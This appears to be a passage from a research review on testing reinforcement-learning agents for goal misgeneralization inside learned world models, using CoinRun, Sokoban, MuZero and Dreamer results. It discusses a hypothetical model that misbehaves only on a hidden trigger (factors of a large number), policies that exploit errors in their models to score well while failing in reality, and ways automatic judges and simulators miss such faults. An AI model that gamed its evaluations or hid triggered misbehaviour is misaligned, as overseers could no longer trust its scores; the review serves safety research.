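| Random play | Random play only | 18.88 | 33.41 | not given |
| Random play | Random, then competent play | 13.01 | 32.09 | not given |

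The extra recordings raised pixel accuracy on competent play by 2.78 decibels, roughly halving the squared error. They also raised controllability from 0.70 to 1.89. Controllability measures how much closer the predictions come to the real pictures when the model receives the true actions instead of random ones. It matters more than pixel accuracy for testing a policy, because if actions hardly change the predicted pictures, a good policy and a faulty one will produce much the same rollout.

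The better model was trained on recordings of both random and competent play, and it had more training, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of competent play. The random play also came from hard levels, while the competent agent had trained on easy ones. On recordings of random play, the better model was slightly less accurate pixel by pixel.

The group's 2025 follow-up, *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, found the same pattern in three other platform games. A model trained further on recordings of an agent rewarded for exploring scored 1.09 on controllability, compared with 0.78 for a model trained further on random play. The agent had learned to make progress by moving right, jumping over obstacles and dealing with enemies.

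A model trained on random play may have almost no examples of the character touching a coin. Competent play supplies them in most episodes, but the coin is always beside the end wall, so the model still has no example of what happens when the character takes a coin halfway along the level. More recordings of this kind would not help, because none would include that case.

A good training score also does not show that a simulator's rollouts are sound. In *Jasmine*, Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained CoinRun simulators on 50 million frames of random play. When they followed Genie's published recipe exactly, the rollouts deteriorated as each generated frame became the input for the next. A small change in how the network receives the action made the rollouts faithful, although the two versions had almost identical training scores.

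### Searching for descriptions of bad situations

Adversarial training, which is older than these simulators, also searches for a model's failures before they happen. An adversary looks for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on them. But the adversary may be unable to construct an input that would expose a failure. Evan Hubinger's essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from Paul Christiano of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. No adversary could trigger the failure during training without factoring the number, but somebody might publish the factors later.

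Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a bad situation without producing one, which makes its job easier. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. "An input that contains the factors of this number" is a valid example. Christiano required that the model still find it easy enough to behave acceptably under every allowed description, and that the adversary find it easy to come up with a bad description if one exists. "Any input that would make the model do something terrible" breaks the first condition, because no model could pass.

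Hubinger turns this into an estimate of how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in deployment:

P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable given α)

Here α is a description, and P(α) is the probability that a situation in deployment fits it. For CoinRun, α might be "the coin is not beside the end wall". If that holds for one deployed level in ten, and the agent runs past the coin in 40% of those levels, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The true rate can't be lower than this, because any failures that don't fit α would add to it.

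A learned simulator makes parts of this proposal practical. The latent vector compactly represents a situation, the adversary uses gradients to decide how to change it, and a person can watch the resulting episode. But the adversary can reach only situations the simulator can generate. This search is narrower than the one Christiano had in mind, since his descriptions could cover situations that nobody can produce.

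A simulator doesn't make the rest of the proposal easier. Hubinger would have a more capable version of the model itself recognize unacceptable behaviour, initially with human help. The estimate also needs P(α) for deployment, but a simulator can at best supply the frequency of a situation in its recordings, which would give a mid-level coin a probability of about zero. Hubinger concludes that the critical requirement is transparency, meaning tools that show what a model is computing well enough to verify that it is acceptable. Without them, an adversary may find no unacceptable behaviour because it didn't look in the right place.

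Some recent work does search for descriptions. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) takes a trained navigation policy, gives a language model a mixture of its successful and failed episodes, and asks it which measurable features of the environment explain the difference. A program keeps a feature only if, among other tests, the policy's success rate differs enough between episodes where the feature is low and episodes where it is high. The remaining features guide the generation of new environments. But the method needs failures to compare with successes. The original CoinRun agent sometimes failed in training levels, but never by running past a coin, so no feature could have explained that failure.

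### A coin halfway along the level

When Shah and colleagues moved the coin to the middle of the level in the real game, their agent typically ignored it and went to the end. A tester could put the same agent in a learned simulator, start from an image with the coin mid-level, and check whether the agent ignores the coin in the rollout too. No one appears to have published this test. The CoinRun draft reports no experiments with moved coins, Güzel and colleagues trained and scored their agents with the coin in its usual place, and Brown and Young tried to predict agents' goals from their training histories without simulating the environment. The test can still be reasoned through without running it.

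GenieRedux's input shows only part of a level, so the model has to invent the layout when the character moves into a new area. The tester should therefore start a few steps before the coin, with the coin already in view. A late start also leaves less time for errors to build up. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies in a world model, starts some rollouts near critical moments because long rollouts can drift into events that look plausible but are physically wrong, including false successes. The tester should also supply several frames, because a single picture of a character in mid-air does not show whether it is rising or falling. When Kazemi and colleagues supplied four frames instead of one, pixel accuracy rose by about 3.5 decibels.

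The tester should also run a control, such as an agent that trained with randomly placed coins and learned to pursue them. A rollout is informative only if the two agents look different in it. The simulator might treat the coin in four ways:

| What the simulator does | Agent that ignores coins | Agent that pursues coins | Can an observer tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the coin in place | Runs past it to the wall | Takes it | Yes |
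| Erases the coin | Runs to the wall | Probably runs to the wall | No |
| Moves the coin to the wall | Takes it at the wall | Takes it at the wall | No, both pass |
| Lets play run on after contact | Runs past it to the wall | Takes it, then probably runs to the wall | Only by noticing the contact |

If the simulator keeps the coin, the observer sees the character pass a coin it could have reached and stop only at the end of the level. The observer would naturally conclude that the agent's goal has misgeneralized, and a few runs in the real game would confirm it. Even in this case, one rollout isn't enough, because the agent sometimes touches a coin by accident.

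If the coin disappears, the observer learns nothing about the agent's goal, because there is no coin left to pursue. An automatic judge that counts collected coins would make this worse. It would fail both the sound agent and the faulty one, and although it would be right about the faulty one, the reason would be unrelated to the fault.

Erasure is a realistic worry because small objects contribute little to a network's average pixel error. Rupprecht and colleagues showed this with Pong by letting the agent see only a generator's reconstruction of each frame. With an ordinary generator, the agent's average score fell from 14 to −8, largely because the reconstruction tended to lose the ball. The score returned to 14 when they made the generator more accurate wherever the picture strongly influenced the agent's choices. That remedy could backfire in CoinRun. If the agent ignores the coin, the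 remedy would not make the generator draw the coin more accurately, and the agent's fault would be harder to detect.

If the simulator moves the coin to the end wall, it shares the agent's blind spot, and the faulty agent passes the test. Only someone who tracked the coin from frame to frame would notice that it had moved.

Failing to end the episode when the agent touches the coin has the opposite effect, because it makes a good agent look faulty. Suppose the coin-pursuing agent jumps to the ledge and touches the coin, but play continues. The agent still has to choose an action, although in training it never saw a picture from after a coin. It is likely to run right, because most levels reward that. The observer then sees the character pass through the coin's position and carry on to the far wall, as the faulty agent does when it runs past the coin. The resemblance is strongest if the simulator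 leaves the coin on the screen after contact.

The CoinRun draft shows that this flaw occurs in practice. Genie-style simulators are prone to it because they predict only the next picture and don't signal when the episode is over. Güzel and colleagues trained a predictor of episode endings that would supply this signal, but every successful episode in its training recordings ended beside the wall. It may have learned that episodes end at walls, and would then let play continue past a mid-level coin. A simple rule that stops the rollout when the character overlaps the coin would be safer, provided that the coin is still there to detect. If it isn't, the tester can replay the agent's actions from the same starting position in the real game, where touching the coin ends the episode at once.

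## Predicting Sokoban agents from simulated play

Nobody seems to have published the moved-coin test in a learned simulator, but Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the step it depends on. They rolled out trained agents in a learned model of the puzzle game Sokoban and measured how well the rollouts predicted what the agents did next in the real game. They compared this with predictions based on the agents' internal computations, including their plans if they had any. In slides about the work, they liken reading plans to recording an animal's brain activity, and simulation to watching the animal in an artificial world.

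### The puzzle and the four agents

In Sokoban, a character pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. It cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. Playing well therefore takes planning, and the four agents plan to different degrees.

MuZero searches ahead with its learned model of reward and value. A Thinker agent also has a learned model, but it learns how to use that model. In the original version, described in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), the agent takes 19 imagined steps before each real one and can look at most five steps ahead. In one level, it imagined four rollouts that pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five real moves.

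DRC is a recurrent network that makes several passes over its memory before each move. It has no world model, but it solves more levels when it gets extra passes, as a planner would. IMPALA is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, Chung and colleagues froze the policy, recorded its play and trained a separate network, the predictor, on the recordings. The predictor had two tasks, both with a horizon of five steps. In action prediction, it had to give the agent's next five actions. In event prediction, it had to say whether the agent would step on a particular blue tile within five steps, that is, to estimate

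P(g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1 for some k from 1 to 5 | S_t, A_t)

where S_t and A_t are the current situation and action, and g is 1 when the character is on the tile and 0 otherwise. The tile has no effect on reward.

Accuracy is a poor score for predicting rare events. If an agent steps on the tile in 5% of five-step windows, a predictor that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time but useless. Chung and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted events that happen with the share of real events that the predictor predicts. A predictor that always predicts "no" has an F1 score of zero.

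### Reading the plan

The simplest predictor received only the current situation and action. Chung and colleagues compared it with predictors that also received the agent's inner state, meaning the intermediate computations behind its next action.

The slides report how much each agent's inner state helped on test levels that the predictor had not seen:

| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Gain in action prediction | Gain in event prediction |
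|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The imagined rollout it visited most often | Large | Large |
| Thinker | All its imagined rollouts | Large | Large |
| DRC | The hidden states of its recurrent network | Moderate | None |
| IMPALA | The last layer of its convolutional network | Minimal | None |

An explicit plan already lists future actions, so the predictor has little left to infer. DRC's hidden states may contain the same kind of information, but the predictor has to learn to decode them from a limited number of recordings.

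### Simulating the agent

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also trained a world model, let the agent act in it, and gave the rollouts to the predictor. If the model matched the game perfectly, the share of rollouts in which the agent stepped on the tile would converge to the true probability.

With an accurate model, simulation predicted the agents' behaviour very well, and better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker did. This supports the basic assumption of the proposed check, that a policy's behaviour in a good learned model predicts its behaviour in the real environment. The comparison with plan reading is less secure because the two methods were tested on different agents, and some agents may be easier to predict than others.

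The predictor also had the advantage of training on real play alongside the rollouts, so it could learn when to rely on them and when to correct them. A tester who moves a coin to an unfamiliar place has no recordings of what the agent does there, and has to rely on the rollout without correcting it.

### Three ways to spoil the model

Chung and colleagues had conjectured that plan reading would beat simulation unless the world model was close to the real game. To test this, they created three situations in which the model would be poor, by making it too small, adding randomness to the game's dynamics, or hiding the character's position.

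Each change causes a different kind of error. A small network cannot represent everything in the picture. The type of model used in Thinker predicts a single outcome for each action, so it makes errors when the dynamics are random. If each move failed one time in ten, for example, a five-move sequence would go as planned only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). When the character's position is hidden, the model has to infer it from earlier moves, and a mistake puts the rest of the rollout in the wrong part of the level.

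Simulation generally lost more accuracy than plan reading in action prediction. The explanation in the slides is that agents with explicit plans can adapt to an inaccurate model because they learned to act with it. DRC and IMPALA never trained in the simulator. When it misplaces a box, they respond to a position that doesn't exist in the real game, and each wrong response leads to another wrong frame.

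A plan also influences the agent's behaviour, whereas a simulation does not. MuZero acts on its plan even when the model behind it is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a corridor is open, MuZero will probably still walk towards it, and somebody who reads the plan will predict that correctly.

Later work on other tasks supports the idea that agents can cope with poor models. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero in two board games and three Atari games. The learned model became less accurate over longer simulations, but the search corrected for the errors and the agent still played well. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested two world-model agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The agents could earn high rewards even when their models' predictions were inaccurate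 after only a few steps.

The same fact limits what a tester can learn from a plan. The plan may reliably show which way the agent will go but wrongly predict what will happen when it gets there.

Neither method held up consistently better for event prediction. An agent doesn't need to track a tile that doesn't affect its reward, so its inner state may contain no information about the tile. A simulation can show the character stepping on the tile only if the model still draws it.

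### The blue tile

Chung and colleagues expected the world model to have trouble with the tile. The model came from Thinker, which normally trains its model with a feature loss:

loss = ‖g(ŝ) − g(s)‖²

Here s is the real next picture, ŝ is the predicted one, and g (not the g in the event formula) is the part of the agent's network that turns a picture into features useful for choosing actions and estimating value. Chung and colleagues (2023) chose this loss so that the model would not waste capacity on inessential details.

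The blue tile is such a detail. If g gives the same features with and without the tile, a prediction that leaves it out has a loss of zero. Chung and colleagues therefore added a loss on the picture, which penalizes the model for every wrong pixel, but the small model still lost the tile.

A pixel loss trains the model only weakly to draw the tile, because one tile is 1% of the picture on a ten-by-ten board. A network that can't reproduce everything will reduce its total error more by getting the walls and boxes right.

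Other researchers have found the same weakness in larger models and more complicated scenes. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, show a model of the video game Hollow Knight that reproduces the background accurately but misses the player's character and the boss. Both are essential to the game, so a model trained with a pixel loss can miss a small object even when it is important. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a ball that disappears from the reconstructions of Cosmos, a video model, although it is still visible in the original. The ball's size may be the cause, but the paper calls that explanation speculative.

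The available remedies help agents more than testers. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's internal state to match a compressed version of each image instead of reconstructing the image. This gave substantial gains on tasks with very small targets, including one shrunk to a third of its usual size, but it leaves a human judge with no pictures to watch. Zhang, Jelley and their co-authors instead marked the important objects in typically 6 to 12 frames and had a separate vision network track them. A tester could mark the coin this way, but only if they already suspect that it matters.

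### From the tile to the coin

Like the blue tile, the coin has little or no effect on the behavior of an agent that runs past coins. Training a simulator with that agent's own features would do almost nothing to preserve information about the coin, so the simulator would inherit the blind spot it is supposed to reveal.

Unlike the tile, the coin earns a reward when touched. But a model could still predict rewards without the coin, because every reward in the original CoinRun levels came beside the end wall.

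A tester can look for this problem before running the agent. Starting from a picture with a coin halfway along the level, the tester makes the character stand still or pace back and forth for a few steps and checks that the coin stays in place. If the coin fades, the simulator can't support any conclusion about whether the agent pursues it. The result on the small model suggests that developers should repeat this test whenever they shrink a simulator to make it faster.

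Plan reading could avoid the problem. If a CoinRun agent had an explicit plan to run right for the next five steps, the tester could draw that path over the real picture of the level, where the coin is certainly present, and see that the path misses it. However, five steps cover only a short stretch of a level, and one missed coin doesn't prove that the agent has the wrong goal, since it may be avoiding an enemy.

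### Finding plans in an agent without a planner

More of DRC's behaviour can be read from its network than its moderate gain in 2024 suggested. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, classifiers with 160 parameters each, on the network's memory. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the character will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

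They then edited the plan to see if the agent would follow it. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's memory to favour the long route, which it would not normally take. Edits to the last layer made the character walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The agent therefore used the planned routes to choose its actions.

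Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that probes were not necessary. In their DRC network, individual channels of the memory correspond to directions of movement, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. Some channels predict moves more than ten steps ahead, beyond the horizon of the 2024 experiments. Changing the channels for the character's movement redirected the agent in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for a probe.

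Taufeeque and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A decoder that relies on such correlations may read plans well on familiar levels but fail on the unusual ones that the tester cares about.

They also found a small mismatch between the agent's goal and its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, but the values the network attaches to routes do not reflect their length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because its search extends routes a few squares at a time and so tends to complete that one first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the mismatch as benign, but it is an example of behavior that fits the reward in ordinary levels and has a different cause from the one we would infer from the reward.

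AI agents can already do part of this analysis. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of six agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question from Bush and colleagues' paper, but not its findings or internet access. On average, the team rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings. It was better at finding representations of future moves than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and it missed that the network searches from both the boxes and the targets. The original paper might have been in the models' training data, although other systems given the same task recovered at most about a fifth of the findings.

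Some newer agents are designed to make their plans easier to read. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains an agent, tested on Sokoban among other games, to generate a picture of the predicted result after each action it proposes. A tester can look through these pictures before the agent moves, but the agent's own network generates them, so they could omit things the agent ignores.

### How far the Sokoban results carry

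The test levels were new to the predictors but were the same kind of puzzle as the training levels, so the experiment shows that simulation can predict an agent's next moves in familiar conditions. After a distribution shift, both the agent and the world model may encounter situations that their training didn't cover. The spoiled models had a known defect, but they too were tested on ordinary Sokoban levels, which is different from testing an accurate model on a level unlike any in its recordings.

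None of the agents had a known proxy goal. They all trained to push boxes onto targets in levels where no simpler goal consistently earned the same reward. A direct test would have used an agent that had learned, for example, to push boxes towards the nearest wall because the targets were always there. A tester could then have moved the targets and compared the agent's simulated and real behaviour.

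Past behaviour alone may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what can be inferred from it, assuming that a world model guides the agent. In CoinRun, for example, recordings from the original levels can't show whether an agent wants the coin or the end wall. The agent's internal plan could show which it wants without a simulator.

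Chung and colleagues trained each world model alongside its agent. The model's training data therefore included many of the situations that agent gets into, which helps explain why simulation worked so well.

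## Checking a policy inside its own model: MuZero and Dreamer

MuZero and Dreamer rely on their models more than the Sokoban agents relied on their simulators. MuZero searches its model before every move, and Dreamer trains its policy on its model's predictions, so a tester can run imagined rollouts without building anything new. But each model learns mostly from its agent's own play, so if a CoinRun agent always runs right, its model has little data on what happens when the agent does anything else.

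### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function turns the current observation into a latent state, a list of numbers that stands for the situation. The dynamics function predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and an action. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a value estimate and a policy prior, which is a probability for each possible action before any search.

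During training, MuZero runs its model through the actions from a stretch of real play. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the value estimate with the rewards that followed (plus a later value estimate from the search), and the policy prior with how often the search tried each action. It does not compare latent states with the observed images.

This design is based on value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it assigns each policy the same value as the real environment does, even if it leaves out other details. A model of the original CoinRun levels could give 10 points for reaching the wall, leave out the coin and still get every value right.

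Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, looked at what information MuZero discards. They trained it on Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun, and for two of the games they trained a separate decoder to turn latent states back into images. In Chaser, the latent state for the current step held the character's exact position, but the one predicted five steps ahead did not. When they also trained the agent to reconstruct images, its latent states kept the position for longer. Their reconstruction loss included a term for the worst pixel, so the network had to reconstruct the hard parts of the scene to do well.

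A decoder would let a tester watch MuZero's rollouts, but its images could mislead the tester. A decoder trained on the original CoinRun levels, where the coin is always beside a wall, might draw a coin there even if the latent state did not encode one.

### Errors grow away from the agent's own behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well the model predicts value. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions from a given state, they defined the value prediction error as

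error = | Σ γᵏ r_k − Σ γᵏ u_k |, summed over k = 0 to h − 1

where r_k is the real reward at step k, u_k is the model's predicted reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For a whole policy, they averaged over the action sequences it would produce.

They first evaluated each agent's usual policy in its own model. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon they tested, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its training data.

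They then took every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

Checking whether a CoinRun agent passed up a coin requires comparing the route it took with the one that reaches the coin. The results of He et al. suggest that the model will be more accurate about the route the agent prefers. Their tests used the agents' training conditions, so a moved coin would add another source of error.

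### Why the search hides the problem

MuZero plays well with this model partly because its search seldom goes where the model is bad. At each point in the search, it tries the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · prior(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the prior gives running right a probability of 0.99 and climbing to a side ledge 0.01, and the two have equal Q. The search will try climbing for the first time only after it has tried running right about 99 times. With a budget of 50 tries, it will never look at the ledge.

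The prior learns to match the agent's usual behaviour, where the model is also most accurate. He et al. confirmed this connection in Cart Pole, where search guided by the prior had smaller value errors than search with a uniform prior. When they removed the prior and let the search explore freely without the value network, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with a perfect model.

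The prior helps the agent but makes testing harder. With it, the imagined rollouts look accurate because they mostly contain what the agent already does. They can predict its next moves well, as they did in Sokoban, but they won't contain the route to the coin. Removing the prior lets the search cover that route, but its predictions there may be wrong.

He et al. caution that their conclusions don't automatically extend to systems that train the model with additional losses. Dreamer is one such system because it also learns to reconstruct its observations.

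### How Dreamer learns in imagination

The third version, DreamerV3, repeats three steps. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happens. The world model trains on samples of this stored experience, learning to predict the next latent state and to decode from it the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues. The policy then trains only on rollouts that the model generates, and a critic network estimates the value of each imagined state.

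*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which can skip the first step. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without access to the game. Its imagined rollouts begin from moments in the recordings, and a learned reward predictor scores them. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time, and was the first agent to do so from recordings alone. People who played inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat.

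A person can watch Dreamer's rollouts because its latent states decode into images. These rollouts aren't necessarily an independent test, though, because the policy has already trained on the same model's predictions. A high score in them is closer to a second training score. If the model contains an error that raises the score, the policy may have learned to exploit it during training.

### Policies that exploit the model

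Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give the standard example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a model on random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing and made fireballs go out as they began to form.

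Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the model's predictions with a setting called temperature. These are the average survival times:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored close to the maximum in the model but slightly worse than random play in the game. More randomness made the tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. Ranking the five controllers by their scores in the model would have put the two that did worst in the game first.

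In model exploitation, the policy learns from incorrect feedback from the model, whereas in goal misgeneralization the feedback during training was correct. The two can look alike after release, since in both cases the policy competently does something its designers didn't want. Exploitation is harder to catch in the agent's own model, because the model's error makes the behaviour look successful.

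In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) analyse how such errors arise. In their example, an agent's usual route leads to a region that gives a reward of 1 per step. Another action leads to a region where every reward is negative, but the agent almost never takes it, so mistakes about that region barely affect the model's training loss. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, so a policy optimized in the model will choose that action every time. They call this the out-of-trajectory problem.

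They also prove a limit on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment. Among other conditions, no action may become more than 1/γ times as likely as it was under the policy that gathered the data. With γ = 0.99, an action that the old policy chose 1% of the time can be chosen at most about 1.01% of the time under the new one. The guarantee therefore covers small updates during training, as intended, but not a policy that behaves very differently from the one that gathered the data.

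### Learning from someone else's data

An agent that keeps acting in the real environment has some protection from these errors. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy goes there and collects data showing a lower reward, which improves the model. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with DreamerV3 on 31 tasks, mostly involving simulated robots.

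One experiment compared an Active agent, which gathered its own data, with two agents that learned only from the Active agent's recordings. The Passive agent had all the recordings from the start. The Tandem agent received the same training batches in the same order as the Active agent, and differed only in its initial weights. In a simple maze, only the Active agent reached the goal. The recordings contained a median of 650 visits to each place on the Active agent's final path, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent's path and 37 for the Tandem agent's. The Passive and Tandem agents had wandered into areas that their models had learned poorly, and couldn't recover.

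The same weakness appeared in many of the other tasks. It persisted to varying degrees even when Chen and colleagues gave the Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step. So a model that is good enough for one policy may be inadequate for another. Results were worse with only recordings of expert play, because they covered fewer situations.

The Passive agent matched the Active agent when 10% of its data came from its own behaviour. An adaptive version collected new data only when the model's error on the agent's current paths exceeded 1.35 times its error on the stored ones, and it needed an average of 5.67% of its data to be its own. A tester could use this ratio as a warning that a rollout has moved away from the model's training data, although calculating it requires some real episodes.

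Self-correction would not fix the CoinRun problem, because an agent that keeps playing the original levels corrects its model only about those levels.

### When the model's own scores give no warning

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy in a learned model of a battle game and tracked its performance in the real game during training. Two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and the policy controls one team. Each imagined episode lasted 1,400 steps, compared with the 15 to 20 that earlier Dreamer agents typically used.

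In early runs, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measure taken inside the model tracked the collapse. The model's reward had a correlation of 0.23 with real wins, and no other internal measure had a correlation stronger than 0.37, positive or negative. Real kills and deaths, by contrast, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with real wins. The heroes were learning to stop fighting because the model gave them too much reward for safely gathering experience and penalized them for dying.

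The model had seemed accurate on the games it was trained on, but on 100 new games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as actually occurred, an error in the policy's favour. Kieto then kept retraining the model on the policy's latest real games, which reduced the ratio to 1.16. Kieto also removed the penalty for dying and kept the policy close to the version that had done best so far in real games. The resulting policy won 70.2% of 600 real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the standard opponent also won none from that side when it played itself.

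These are single training runs against one opponent, so the percentages may not carry over. The collapse is still a problem for the proposed check, where testers confirm only the suspicious rollouts in the real environment. A policy that was losing nearly every real game produced no suspicious scores in its imagined ones. When a policy has trained in the model used to test it, testers also need to test a sample of its apparent successes in the real environment.

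Policies don't always exploit errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where a jointed pendulum must swing upright, using three training seeds and ten episodes each. This is probably because the agent predicts only a short way ahead and replans from a real observation at every step. A tester who runs a long imagined rollout loses both advantages.

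### Which part carries the proxy goal

An agent such as Dreamer has four parts where a proxy goal could sit: the representation, the dynamics, the reward predictor and the policy. Suppose a tester starts a rollout from a CoinRun picture with the coin halfway along, and the agent's fault lies mainly in one part. The rollout would look different in each case:

| Part with the proxy goal | What the decoded pictures show | Where the model predicts the reward |
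|---|---|---|
| Representation | No coin, or a coin at the wall, from the first picture | At the wall |
| Dynamics | The coin at first, which then fades or moves to the wall | At the wall |
| Reward predictor | The coin stays in place and the character runs past it | At the wall |
| Policy | The coin stays in place and the character runs past it | Nowhere, because the character missed the coin |

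Only a fault in the policy shows up in the predicted reward. Such a fault could arise if the model learned about coins from varied recordings, while the policy practised only from starting points with the coin at the wall. An automatic judge that adds up predicted rewards would detect this fault. In the other three cases, the same judge would record a success.

A person can spot a faulty reward predictor because the picture shows the character missing the coin while the model predicts 10 points. To confirm the cause, the tester can override the policy, steer the character onto the coin, and read the predicted reward there. A reward near zero suggests the fault is in the reward predictor, while one near 10 suggests it is in the policy.

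This distinction is especially clear in PlaNet, an agent Ngo and colleagues describe, because it has no trained policy. At each step it generates many possible action sequences, predicts the result of each with its dynamics model, scores them with its reward predictor, and refines the best ones. If the representation and dynamics are sound, a wrong goal can only come from the reward predictor. Ngo and colleagues argue that better dynamics can worsen goal misgeneralization, and their argument is easiest to follow with such an agent.

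Suppose the reward predictor assigns 10 points for reaching the wall and nothing for the coin, and a chasm lies just before the wall. With crude dynamics, the agent misjudges the jump and falls into the chasm half the time. With better dynamics, it crosses 95% of the time, and its average predicted score rises from 5 to 9.5. It still never goes for the coin, so its real reward hasn't improved, but 45% of its runs have changed from capability failures into goal misgeneralization. This does little harm in CoinRun, but a robot that efficiently pursues the wrong goal may do more damage than one that falls over. Better dynamics help a person who watches the rollouts, since the coin is more likely to stay in the right place, but they don't help a judge that relies on the same reward predictor.

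A tester can see faults in the dynamics by following the coin from frame to frame. Faults in the representation appear earlier, because the first decoded picture differs from the real one. Delgrange and colleagues give an example of how a representation can merge situations whose difference matters. An agent reaches situation A in 90% of episodes and situation B in 10%, and its usual action earns the same reward in both, so the representation treats them as one. A different action earns 2 points in A but loses 20 in B. If the agent discovers the 2 points and switches, its average result is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20, or −0.2. A CoinRun representation might merge two levels with different coin positions in the same way if the agent runs right in both.

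MuZero produces no pictures, and its output is the same in the first three rows of the table, a series of zeros followed by a 10. Even a tester who suspects a fault can't tell from those numbers which part to repair. In real agents, several parts may share the fault, since they learn together from the same levels.

### Agents with no explicit model

The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues was built without a world model, as were many other capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a sufficiently general agent must have learned one, and that an outsider can extract it from the agent's choices alone. If this result applies to these agents, a tester could check them inside their own learned models too.

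The theorem concerns agents that accept goals as instructions. A goal may have several steps in sequence, and its depth n is the number of steps. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal ψ up to depth n,

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves ψ)

Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with

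| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices determine the probabilities.

For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 101 steps, the error on a transition with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat that transition as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The paper also proves that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model.

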